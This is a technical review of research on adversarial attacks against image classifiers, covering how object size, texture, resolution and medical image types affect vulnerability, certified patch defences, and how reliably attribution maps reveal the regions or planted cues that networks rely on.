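Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, wanted to predict which images are easy to attack without using a network's gradient. They defined three measures for an image x with C colour channels and H by W pixels:

object area ratio = ‖M‖₁ / (C·H·W)

image texture intensity = ‖f ∗ x‖₁ / (C·H·W)

object texture intensity = ‖M ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁ / (C·H·W)

M is a mask with a 1 at every pixel of the object and a 0 elsewhere. The Sobel filter f responds to abrupt changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For ImageNet, the masks came from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object.

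Object texture intensity is proportional to the object's share of the image multiplied by the average texture inside the object. An object that fills 40% of the image with an average texture of 0.05 therefore scores the same as one that fills 10% with an average texture of 0.2.

The team ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by this combined measure and attacked the 10% with the lowest scores. Most were transfer attacks, in which the team made the adversarial examples on one network and tested them on others. The table shows how much higher the success rate was for these photographs than for randomly chosen ones.

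| Attack | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, made on one network | 13.39 |
| Untargeted, made on several networks together | 13.55 |
| Targeted, made on one network | 6.79 |
| Made on an ordinary network, tested on adversarially trained ones | 12.24 |

None of these figures is for object area alone, which was tested only in a comparison of the three measures using untargeted transferred attacks. Ranking by area beat random selection and usually beat ranking by the texture of the whole image, while the combined measure beat both in every case. Whole-image texture includes the background, so this doesn't show that an object's size matters more than its texture.

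Liang and colleagues also tested the combined measure on 200 images of polyps in the gut, using an iterative attack at 4/255. The networks had to outline each polyp, and performance was measured by how closely the outline matched a hand-drawn one. The attack again reduced performance more on low-scoring images. An error of a few pixels affects a larger share of a small polyp than of a large one, which could explain part of this result.

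### What the success rates include

The ImageNet success rates include every photograph that a network misclassifies after the attack, even those it misclassified before. Suppose a network gets 20% of all clean photographs wrong and 30% of the low-scoring ones, and an attack overturns 60% of the correct predictions in both groups. The success rates are then 68% and 72%, although the attack works equally well on both. If the attack overturns only 10% of correct predictions, the rates are 28% and 37%, and the gap grows from 4 points to 9. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network usually overturn few of a robust network's predictions, so the 12.24-point gain may largely reflect how hard the photographs were to classify before the attack.

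Small objects are harder to recognise even without an attack. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) examines ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Doubling the input size raised accuracy by 19.93 percentage points on 868 of these photographs with small objects.

Transferred attacks also depend on how similar the two networks are. Attacking each network with its own gradient would avoid this, but at 10/255 such an attack fools an ordinary network on nearly every image, so there is little variation to explain. A better measure is the size of the change needed to fool the network on each image. Liang and colleagues used two attacks that repeatedly query the target network to make this change as small as they can. Low-scoring photographs needed smaller changes, in ℓ∞ with one attack and in ℓ2 with the other. This is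 the best evidence in the study, although it too concerns only the combined measure.

### Why background pixels could matter

The background may explain why object area matters under an ℓ∞ limit, even though the number of pixels in a feature cancels out in the linear analysis. If the network gives any weight to background pixels that favour neither class, those pixels lower the average contrast and, with it, the ℓ∞ threshold.

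If a network weights all pixels equally, its classification of an object with a contrast of 0.2 withstands a perturbation budget of 0.1 when the object fills half of the image, but only 0.02 when it fills a tenth. The budget of 10/255, about 0.039, lies between those values. A network that ignored the background would withstand 0.2 in both cases.

Two experiments fit this explanation. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports attacks on ImageNet networks using 1,130 photographs, either whole or cropped to the object and enlarged to the same input size. FGSM was less effective on the crops. The paper's explanation is that whole photographs contain more pixels that an attacker can use even though they hardly affect the decision. However, the networks were trained mostly on pictures of single objects, so whole scenes may simply have differed more from their training data.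 The result may also not hold for iterative attacks.

The other experiment changed the network instead of the image. It used the training method from *Top-GAP* (2024), which limits the area a network can use for its prediction. The table shows percentage accuracy on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, under 40 steps of PGD at 1/255.

| Network | Ordinary training | With the area limit |
|---|---|---|
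| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 30.1 | 46.3 |

Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On images of wood, accuracy under attack rose less, by 8.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 1 point for ConvNeXt-tiny. Using a smaller area therefore seems to help against faint changes, but the attack budget was very small, and adversarial training gives much more protection.

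### Certified accuracy and object size

The opposite kind of attacker repaints one small region completely, as in the patch attacks described earlier. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, developed a defence that can prove its prediction safe from any patch of a given size. It works as follows:

1. Hide part of the image with each of 36 masks in turn. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If all 36 predictions agree, return that class.
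2. If they disagree, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all of these predictions match the one made with the first mask alone, return that class.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority prediction.

The guarantee holds for any image that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks. If one mask hides the patch, the network therefore predicts the correct class whichever second mask is added. A mask that leaves the patch visible may lead to a wrong prediction, but step 2 also pairs it with a mask that hides the patch. The network classifies the image correctly under that pair, so the wrong prediction fails the test.

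With a vision transformer on ImageNet, the defence had 83.9% accuracy on clean images. It guaranteed a correct prediction for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere. This certified accuracy was generally higher for images with larger objects, measured by the area of the boxes around them. Xiang and colleagues say this is because the patch can completely cover a small object. Tramèr and colleagues made the same point about small objects and ℓ2 changes.

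The masks probably make the effect of size look larger than it is. The patch is 32 pixels wide and the image 224, so the patch can start at 193 positions along each side. Six masks per side can cover all these positions only if each mask is at least 64 pixels wide. Two such masks can hide about 16% of the image, far more than the patch can. If the object disappears behind them, the image will usually fail certification, even if the patch is too small to hide the object.

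Certified accuracy was 100% for some classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but 4% for screens and for the Appenzeller, a breed of dog. Xiang and colleagues compared these figures with the average object size in each class and found that size did not explain all the variation.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, a patch version of Auto-PGD with 100 steps at one random location reduced the accuracy of an ordinary vision transformer without the defence to 1.7%. With 200 steps and ten locations, accuracy fell to zero, so the attack's success did not vary with object size.

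### The same picture with more pixels

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) studied resolution by resizing whole images, which changes the number of pixels an object covers but not its share of the picture. Three sets of large images were shrunk to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The sets contained vegetable seeds, food, and synthetic pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them. Separate networks were trained for each set and size, using four network designs and four types of training or defence, for a total of 192 networks.

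The attack followed the gradient in small steps, with practically no limit on the total change, and stopped at the first wrong prediction. For each network, the team recorded the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Since this is an average over all colour values, multiplying it by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total ℓ2 change. The table shows results for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, and gives the typical change as a root mean square on a scale of 0 to 255.

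| Images | Typical change per value, 64 → 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 change, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| Synthetic pictures | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

As images grew, attacks on these networks needed a smaller, less visible change to each value but a larger total ℓ2 change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as images grow. This is true of the change to each value, but an attacker with a fixed limit on total ℓ2 change would have found the larger images harder to attack. Some undefended networks became more vulnerable by both measures. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the synthetic pictures, the total ℓ2 change fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

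According to the linear formulas, if a network used the same features with the same contrast at every image size, the typical change per value would stay constant and the total ℓ2 change would grow with the square root of the number of pixels, by a factor of 6.25. The actual increases were between 1.3 and 2.6, so the networks did not make full use of the additional pixels to resist the attack.

The network's input size cannot explain all of this. One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, yet on the food images, the mean squared change needed to fool its undefended version still fell by a factor of 6.5. The larger originals contain finer detail and give the attacker more values to adjust, and either difference could contribute.

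*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) had already suggested that larger images may be easier to attack, based on ImageNet photographs between 56 and 224 pixels wide. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is the geometry of large images or the design of the networks. Neither study shows what happens when an object shrinks within an image of fixed size.

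### Why medical classifiers are easy to attack

The sign of disease in a medical scan may be only a few pixels wide. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* explains that doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from a small number of focal lesions. These include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and small haemorrhages.

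In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Each network had to separate two classes, such as benign and malignant skin lesions. The table shows percentage accuracy, with attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The last column gives the AUC on clean images, the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing would give 50%.

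| Images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Clean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.03 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 81.91 |
| Chest X-ray | 93.99 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 61.25 |
| Skin | 87.62 | 29.98 | 0.43 | 78.74 |

Even with pixel changes limited to 0.3/255, PGD reduced accuracy on the chest X-rays to 0.56%. These changes are less than half a grey level, so saving the image with the usual 256 levels would remove them.

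The networks were probably sensitive to patterns much fainter than the lesions, and these results do not suggest that the attacks erased the lesions themselves. A visible lesion normally differs from the surrounding tissue by much more than one grey level, so a linear classifier that used only the lesion would withstand an attack with this budget. The chest X-ray network, which had to detect a collapsed lung, may hardly have recognised the disease at all. Its accuracy of 94% with an AUC of only 61% suggests that it classified almost every image as healthy.

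Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the vulnerability. Gradient maps of some medical images had larger areas of steep slope than those of ordinary photographs, which they attribute to complex biological textures. Moving away from the original image also raised the loss much more sharply for medical images than for photographs, which they attribute mainly to networks that are too complex for the task. That explanation is plausible, but every network was a ResNet-50, so the experiments do not show that a smaller one would have been safer.

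The gap between medical images and ordinary photographs is probably smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares the medical results with budgets above 8/255 for photographs, but that figure comes from targeted attacks, which are harder. In the *Saccader* tests, untargeted PGD at 2/255 was enough to defeat an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Ma and colleagues also found that the changes extended far outside the lesions and that the attacks shifted Grad-CAM maps from the lesion to irrelevant areas. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the changes would cover the image even if only the lesion mattered. The spread made the attacks easy to detect. A detector using the network's internal features had an AUC above 98% for all the attacks, but the attacker did not try to evade it.

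Classifiers can be vulnerable to these attacks even when they do not rely on small lesions. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports PGD attacks on microscope images of tumours, where the evidence is usually texture spread across the tissue. Attacks with a budget of 0.0015, or about 0.4/255, reduced the AUC for classifying kidney cancers from 0.960 to 0.429. For stomach cancers, which the network classified less accurately before the attack, the AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.000.

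### Signals of known size in CT images

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that looks for faint signals in CT scans of a phantom, an artificial object in which the size and contrast of every signal are known. Hospitals could use the network instead of human observers to test how far they can lower the radiation dose before details disappear.

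The phantom was a plastic block with ten cylindrical inserts between 3 and 7 mm wide. Their contrast was 45 or 55 Hounsfield units, the CT scale for how strongly a material absorbs X-rays. Each image showed one insert or none, and an insert filled less than a tenth of the image. The network gave a score from 0 (no insert) to 3 (certainly an insert) and estimated the insert's position. It had learned both tasks from human observers' judgements of 30,000 images.

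The team used FGSM and the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack. An attack on the score succeeded if it changed the score the network had originally given, for example from 3 to 2. FGSM succeeded on up to 75% of images with changes that were hard to see. Against the position estimate, its success rate was about 25% for small changes and 42% for moderate ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 52% of images for the score and 55% for the position.

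Balli and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which reduced the Carlini-Wagner success rate to 7.3% when they trained against attacks on the score and to 12.5% when they trained against attacks on both outputs. The network agreed with human observers as well as it had before.

The true gain is probably smaller. With no fixed budget, a Carlini-Wagner search that works well should eventually fool the network on almost every image. Here it did worse than single-step FGSM, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. After training against attacks on the score, FGSM still succeeded on about 60% of images at a budget of 0.1, so the iterative attack must have missed many adversarial examples, possibly because the team had to convert the network's single output into four artificial class scores to run it. The evidence for robustness to small changes is better, because FGSM at budgets up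 to about 0.01 almost never succeeded against the trained network.

The phantom contains inserts of five sizes at two contrasts, but Balli and colleagues report success rates only for all inserts together, so their results do not separate the effects of size and contrast. They also compared 93 statistical features of the original and attacked images. Overall brightness hardly changed, but a measure of local texture rose by about 35% when FGSM changed the score. The network therefore seems to respond to fine texture as well as to the insert.

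### Newer studies of tumours and lung disease

Other recent work confirms that attacks with small budgets succeed on many kinds of scan. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies under attack of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* reports that PGD and the Basic Iterative Method were more effective than FGSM on the same three types of scan. The differences between scan types are weak evidence about the effect of lesion size, because the networks, diseases and image qualities also differ.

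In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), FGSM and PGD both lowered the performance of all the networks tested. In one example, each attack changed the prediction to "no finding" for an X-ray labelled as showing fluid around the lungs. A radiologist could presumably still see the fluid, since the attacks made only faint changes.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) appears to offer more direct evidence about lesions. The networks label the tissue type of each pixel in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. The attack greatly reduced accuracy on tumour pixels while overall accuracy stayed high. This does not show that tumours are naturally easier to attack, because the attack's loss function was aimed mainly at the tumour classes. Overall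 accuracy can stay high because most pixels are healthy.

Findings on image resolution are mixed. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) reports that networks trained on shrunken MRI scans without data augmentation were less robust to transferred attacks. This seems to contradict the study of seeds, food and synthetic pictures, where attacks on smaller images needed larger changes per value. The missing augmentation may explain part of the difference, and the MRI result concerns attacks created on other networks.

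### Separating object size from difficulty and reliance

A fair comparison would use images that differ only in the size of the object. Experimenters could paste the same object at several sizes onto the same background, keep its contrast fixed, and count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. They would also need to account for the network's confidence, which is likely to be lower for small objects.

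Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, ran PGD on networks for eight tasks using chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue. They counted only images that the networks had originally classified correctly, and found that success rates dropped sharply when the original confidence was above 0.95. They suggest that images classified with high confidence lie further from other classes.

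The attack itself may also be responsible. As published, it steps along the gradient of the predicted probability without taking signs. With two classes, this gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. It is about 19 times smaller at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.75, so the attack takes much shorter steps on images classified with high confidence. If large objects produce more confident predictions, an attack like this could fail on them more often even if they were no more robust.

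The surroundings of a small object can also contain useful information. *Exploiting Patch Sizes and Resolutions for Multi-Scale Deep Learning* describes mammogram classifiers that use image sections of several sizes. Small lesions were easiest to classify in small or medium sections. Medium sections sometimes worked better, which suggests that the tissue around the lesion helped. Cropping tightly to a lesion would remove this information and change the lesion's size.

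Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the size of the object, which may not be what the network uses. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag would have used the same small tag whether the horse was large or small. In medicine, *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* describes a network for diabetic retinopathy whose Grad-CAM map highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but missed microaneurysms near the edge of the retina. The network may have ignored the microaneurysms, but Grad-CAM maps are coarse and may not show something so small.

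## Attribution maps tested where the deciding region is known

Attribution maps are hard to check on ordinary images because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Researchers have therefore tested these maps on images where they control which region decides the class.

### How the methods score pixels

Three methods appear in most of these tests. Here f_c is the network's score for class c.

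- Input gradients score pixel i by the size of its slope, |∂f_c/∂xᵢ|.
- Integrated gradients compares the image x with a reference image x′, usually all black. A pixel's score is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times its average slope along the straight line from x′ to x. The scores add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′).
- Grad-CAM uses the feature maps Aᵏ of a late convolutional layer. It averages the slope of f_c over each map to get a weight wₖ, adds up the maps as Σ wₖAᵏ, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

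Variations on these methods include SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass. LIME instead hides random groups of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

Two of the methods can have trouble with small marks. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives a black mark a score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero whatever the network does. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical grids of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image 224 pixels wide. Each cell is then 32 or 16 pixels wide, so the 8 by 8 white square from the earlier example would fill a sixteenth or a quarter of one cell.

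Readers of all these maps are likely to assume that pixels with larger scores mattered more to the prediction. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption for input gradients.

### A digit and an uninformative block

Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which decides the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals whatever the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

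Both standard and robust networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the digit decides the class. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks in two standard networks, a ResNet18 and a fully connected network. They highlighted only the digit in robust versions of these networks, trained under an ℓ2 limit.

The result was the same for 2s and 4s, for 3s and 7s, and for all ten digits. Shah and colleagues also tried five other attribution methods on the standard networks, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. All five highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

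One of the five was occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the effect on the score. Because occlusion changes the image directly, its result suggests that the null block had some influence on the score. The blanking test counted only changes in the predicted class, so it does not rule out a small influence.

### Feature leakage

In a control experiment with the digit at the top of every training and test image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted the digit and largely ignored the null block. The null block still contained the square with diagonals, so that pattern cannot be what attracts the gradient. The gradient likely highlights the null block in the original dataset because other images there have a digit in the same position.

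The gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their deciding features, an effect Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. This effect requires the network to learn separate detectors for separate positions. It apparently does, since networks trained with the digit always at the top were only about 55% accurate when it was at the bottom, barely better than guessing.

They also proved a version of this for simplified data. Each input consists of d blocks, and the class y is +1 or −1. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal y · u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1, and the last d/2 blocks never contain it. Every block also contains random noise of length at most η.

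The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units, and it requires η < 1/(10d). Under these conditions there exists a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has two properties for every input:

1. It has the same non-zero length in each of the first d/2 blocks.
2. It is zero in each of the last d/2 blocks.

The gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes contain the signal from blocks that never do, but it gives no information about which block contains it in this input.

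The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, but other maximum-margin classifiers may not be leaky. An experiment makes it more likely that training finds a leaky one. With ten single-pixel blocks, no noise and 10,000 hidden units, a standard network was 100% accurate and had equal gradients at all five possible positions. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.35 had a large gradient only at the pixel that contained the signal.

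### What leakage means for an attacker

Leakage makes a gradient map a poor guide to what decided a clean prediction, but the sensitivity it reveals may be useful to an attacker. The ten-pixel data make it possible to calculate how useful. Suppose the third pixel is 1, the rest are 0, and the class is +1. One classifier simply adds up the first five pixels. Another counts a pixel only when it is more than 0.5 away from zero:

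score = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)], summed over the first five pixels

Both classify every clean input correctly. The first has a slope of 1 at all five pixels, like the standard network. The second has a nonzero slope only at the third pixel, like the robust network. The table gives the size of the ℓ∞ change that brings each score to zero, or to the point where any further change makes it negative.

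| Pixels the attacker may change | Simple sum | With thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The four that contain no signal | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| The one that decided the class | 1 | 1.5 |

In both cases, an attacker who leaves the deciding pixel alone needs a much smaller budget than one who can change only that pixel. No linear classifier can withstand a budget above 0.2 on these data, so a network trained to withstand 0.35 has to learn a non-linear rule, such as a threshold. That would also explain why its gradient no longer leaks to other pixels.

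The same reasoning should apply to BlockMNIST, although this is an inference. An attacker can still add evidence for another class at a location that did not affect the clean prediction, in this case by drawing faint strokes of the other digit over the null block. Shah and colleagues similarly interpret the gradients in the null block as showing how the network would respond if the block's contents changed, but they report no attack confined to that block.

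A clean gradient map can also mislead in the other direction. The second classifier's gradient is zero at the four empty pixels, but an attacker with a budget above 0.625 can change its decision by altering only those pixels. PGD started from the original input would not find this attack, for the same reason it failed on the patch classifier.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat leakage as a fault in the network rather than in the map. Using integrated gradients, they measured leakage of 3.597 in a BlockMNIST network with 99.17% accuracy. Editing the network's weights using a single corrected example reduced the leakage to 2.417 and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 99.03%. Their description of the original network as relying on the null block seems too strong, because blanking the block hardly ever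 changed a prediction in the earlier study. They did not test whether the edit makes the null block harder to attack, which would be more useful to know.

### Retraining on the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels

Ordinary photographs have no null block. To test input gradients there, Shah and colleagues developed DiffROAR, which compares the pixels that a map ranks highest with those it ranks lowest:

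1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

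A positive result means the highly ranked pixels contain more usable information about the class. A random ranking would give zero on average. The table shows the results averaged over five runs.

| Images and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), fully connected | Positive | Positive and considerably larger |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Close to random for most k | Positive |
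| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

ImageNet-10 is a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. On the last two datasets, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest, which gives a negative score. Not every design scored below zero: with k at 20%, three other standard designs scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points. Adversarial training at 6/255 raised all three to roughly 15.

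DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume the two networks learn the same features. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object to retraining for this reason.

The problem is worse when an image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a watermark and a horse both identify the class, and the original network uses only the watermark. A correct map would rank the watermark highest, but a new network trained on the low-ranked pixels could do equally well by using the horse. The DiffROAR score would then be close to zero even though the map was right. The negative results are therefore strong evidence that large gradients do not mark the most informative pixels, but weaker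 evidence about what the networks relied on.

### Using a confined attack as the known answer

When a faint attack is confined to one region, the region that decides the classification is known, as it is with the visible patches described earlier. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) used such attacks to compare three attribution methods on Inception v3 in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*.

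The researchers took 112 photographs themselves, so that none could have been in the training data. An automatic method divided each photograph into regions by colour, and they attacked up to ten of the largest regions separately. Each attack used the targeted Basic Iterative Method, with "wolf spider" as the target class. After discarding the failed attacks, they had 608 adversarial examples.

For each example, they took LIME's most influential superpixels, from the top one to the top twenty, and compared them with the attacked region. For the gradient methods, they took the same number of highest-scoring pixels. They measured the match with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. They ranked the three methods from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) in each of the 12,160 comparisons.

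| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 |
| Input gradients | 2.58 |

A second measure of overlap gave almost identical ranks. All three methods found the attacked region much better than a random choice of pixels would. Input gradients did worst, even though the attack itself follows the gradient. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot show which pixels an attacker changed. A similar limitation may explain part of the result for deep networks.

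The comparison also favours LIME because the attacked regions were connected areas of similar colour. LIME selects whole areas of this kind, whereas the gradient methods pick individual pixels that can be scattered. Mean ranks also do not show how large the differences between methods were. Göpfert and colleagues recognise that the attacked region is an incomplete reference answer, because pixels outside it can still contribute to both the old and the new prediction.

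An attribution map that locates an attacked region has not necessarily located the evidence for a clean prediction, because the network may not have relied on that region before the attack, as with LaVAN's corner patches.

### Maps of networks that rely on a planted cue

Tests with planted cues come closer to the practical problem of finding a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added one of three cues to a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

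They first confirmed which networks relied on a cue by adding it to images that each network had assigned to another class and counting how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. A network counted as relying on the cue if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

A correct map for an image with the tag should highlight the tag if the network relies on it, but not if the network is normal. The table shows the structural similarity between the maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The first number in each cell is for a network that relies on the tag and the second for a normal one.

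| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers are nearly as high as the first, so the first numbers alone don't show that the methods work fairly well or that guided backpropagation is the best. For dogs, the input gradients of the normal network resembled the ideal map more closely than those of the network that relied on the tag. A map that highlights a tag is thus weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

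The problem is harder for a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert the user. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, but a user would have no normal network to compare with, and the maps of two normal networks might differ as much.

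They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a network that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The SmoothGrad median was still 3 when participants were told about possible cues.

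*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares the explanations of networks with and without a spurious cue, but is more optimistic, arguing that some methods may detect cues the user does not know about.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to associate a white 5 by 5 pixel square in the corner with automobiles. It was 98.0% accurate on images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones. When the square was present, the highest point of the attribution map fell inside it in 96% of images for a gradient-based saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, the highest point still fell in the same corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively.

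An attentive user might therefore notice that Grad-CAM highlights an empty corner. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which may explain part of the difference. It is debatable whether highlighting the empty corner is correct. The missing square may lower the network's score for "automobile", in which case the corner did matter, or the map may only show where the network would respond if a square appeared.

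### What makes a cue easier to find

The evidence is mixed on whether maps locate a bright, common cue more easily than a faint, rare one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a three-class CIFAR-10 task and used a method that links a prediction to pixels in the training images. The share of the top 10% of pixels that fell inside the patch rose as the patch became more common in training.

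In their 2024 benchmark, Yang and colleagues planted backdoor triggers and tested nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and traffic signs. They measured what share of the trigger fell within each method's highest-scoring pixels. Making the trigger more visible did not help the methods find it, and the share of training images with the trigger had little effect. They suggest that a network needs less precise tuning of its weights to learn a clear trigger. If so, the high-contrast marks that best withstand ℓ∞ attacks are not necessarily the ones that attribution maps show best.

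Gradient-based methods and those related to integrated gradients generally located the triggers better than methods related to Grad-CAM. Input gradients worked better with the sign discarded, while Grad-CAM worked better when it explained the predicted probability instead of the logit. Comparing every method with the same settings can therefore put some at a disadvantage.

### Small shapes and the meaning of a correct map

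Researchers can freely vary the size and position of the deciding object in synthetic images. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class. Networks classified about 99% of these images correctly. The team used the known shapes mainly to check the scores that researchers use to judge attribution maps when the deciding region is unknown.

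Average Drop, a popular score, measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted pixels are kept. It had the weakest correlation with the truth. On ImageNet, a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real methods. The team's score, ARCC, agreed best with the known shapes. On ImageNet, ARCC gave integrated gradients 0.44 and DeepLift, a related method, 0.54 on one network, but 0.17 and 0.07 on another, so a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for the next.

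*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) reports a larger gap on its own synthetic data. The overlap between the map and the true region was 10.4% for CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and 30.7% for Grad-CAM. Two generative methods reached 87.2% and 91.4%. However, such methods learn how the classes differ in the data, so a map that outlined every real difference would not reveal that a classifier used only a corner tag.

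Researchers also disagree about which pixels a correct map should highlight. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, illustrate the problem with two pixels:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal that decides the class and d is unrelated noise. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves s. It gives both pixels weights of the same size, although x₂ alone contains no information about the class. A pixel like x₂ is called a suppressor, and gradients, LIME and similar methods highlight it.

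Gjølbye and colleagues count attribution to the suppressor x₂ as a false positive, because they want a map to show pixels that are statistically related to the class. For predicting attacks, a map is more useful if it shows the pixels that affect the score, whether or not they are related to the class. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the score by 2ε, and half of that drop comes from changing x₂, so a map without x₂ would miss half of the network's vulnerability.

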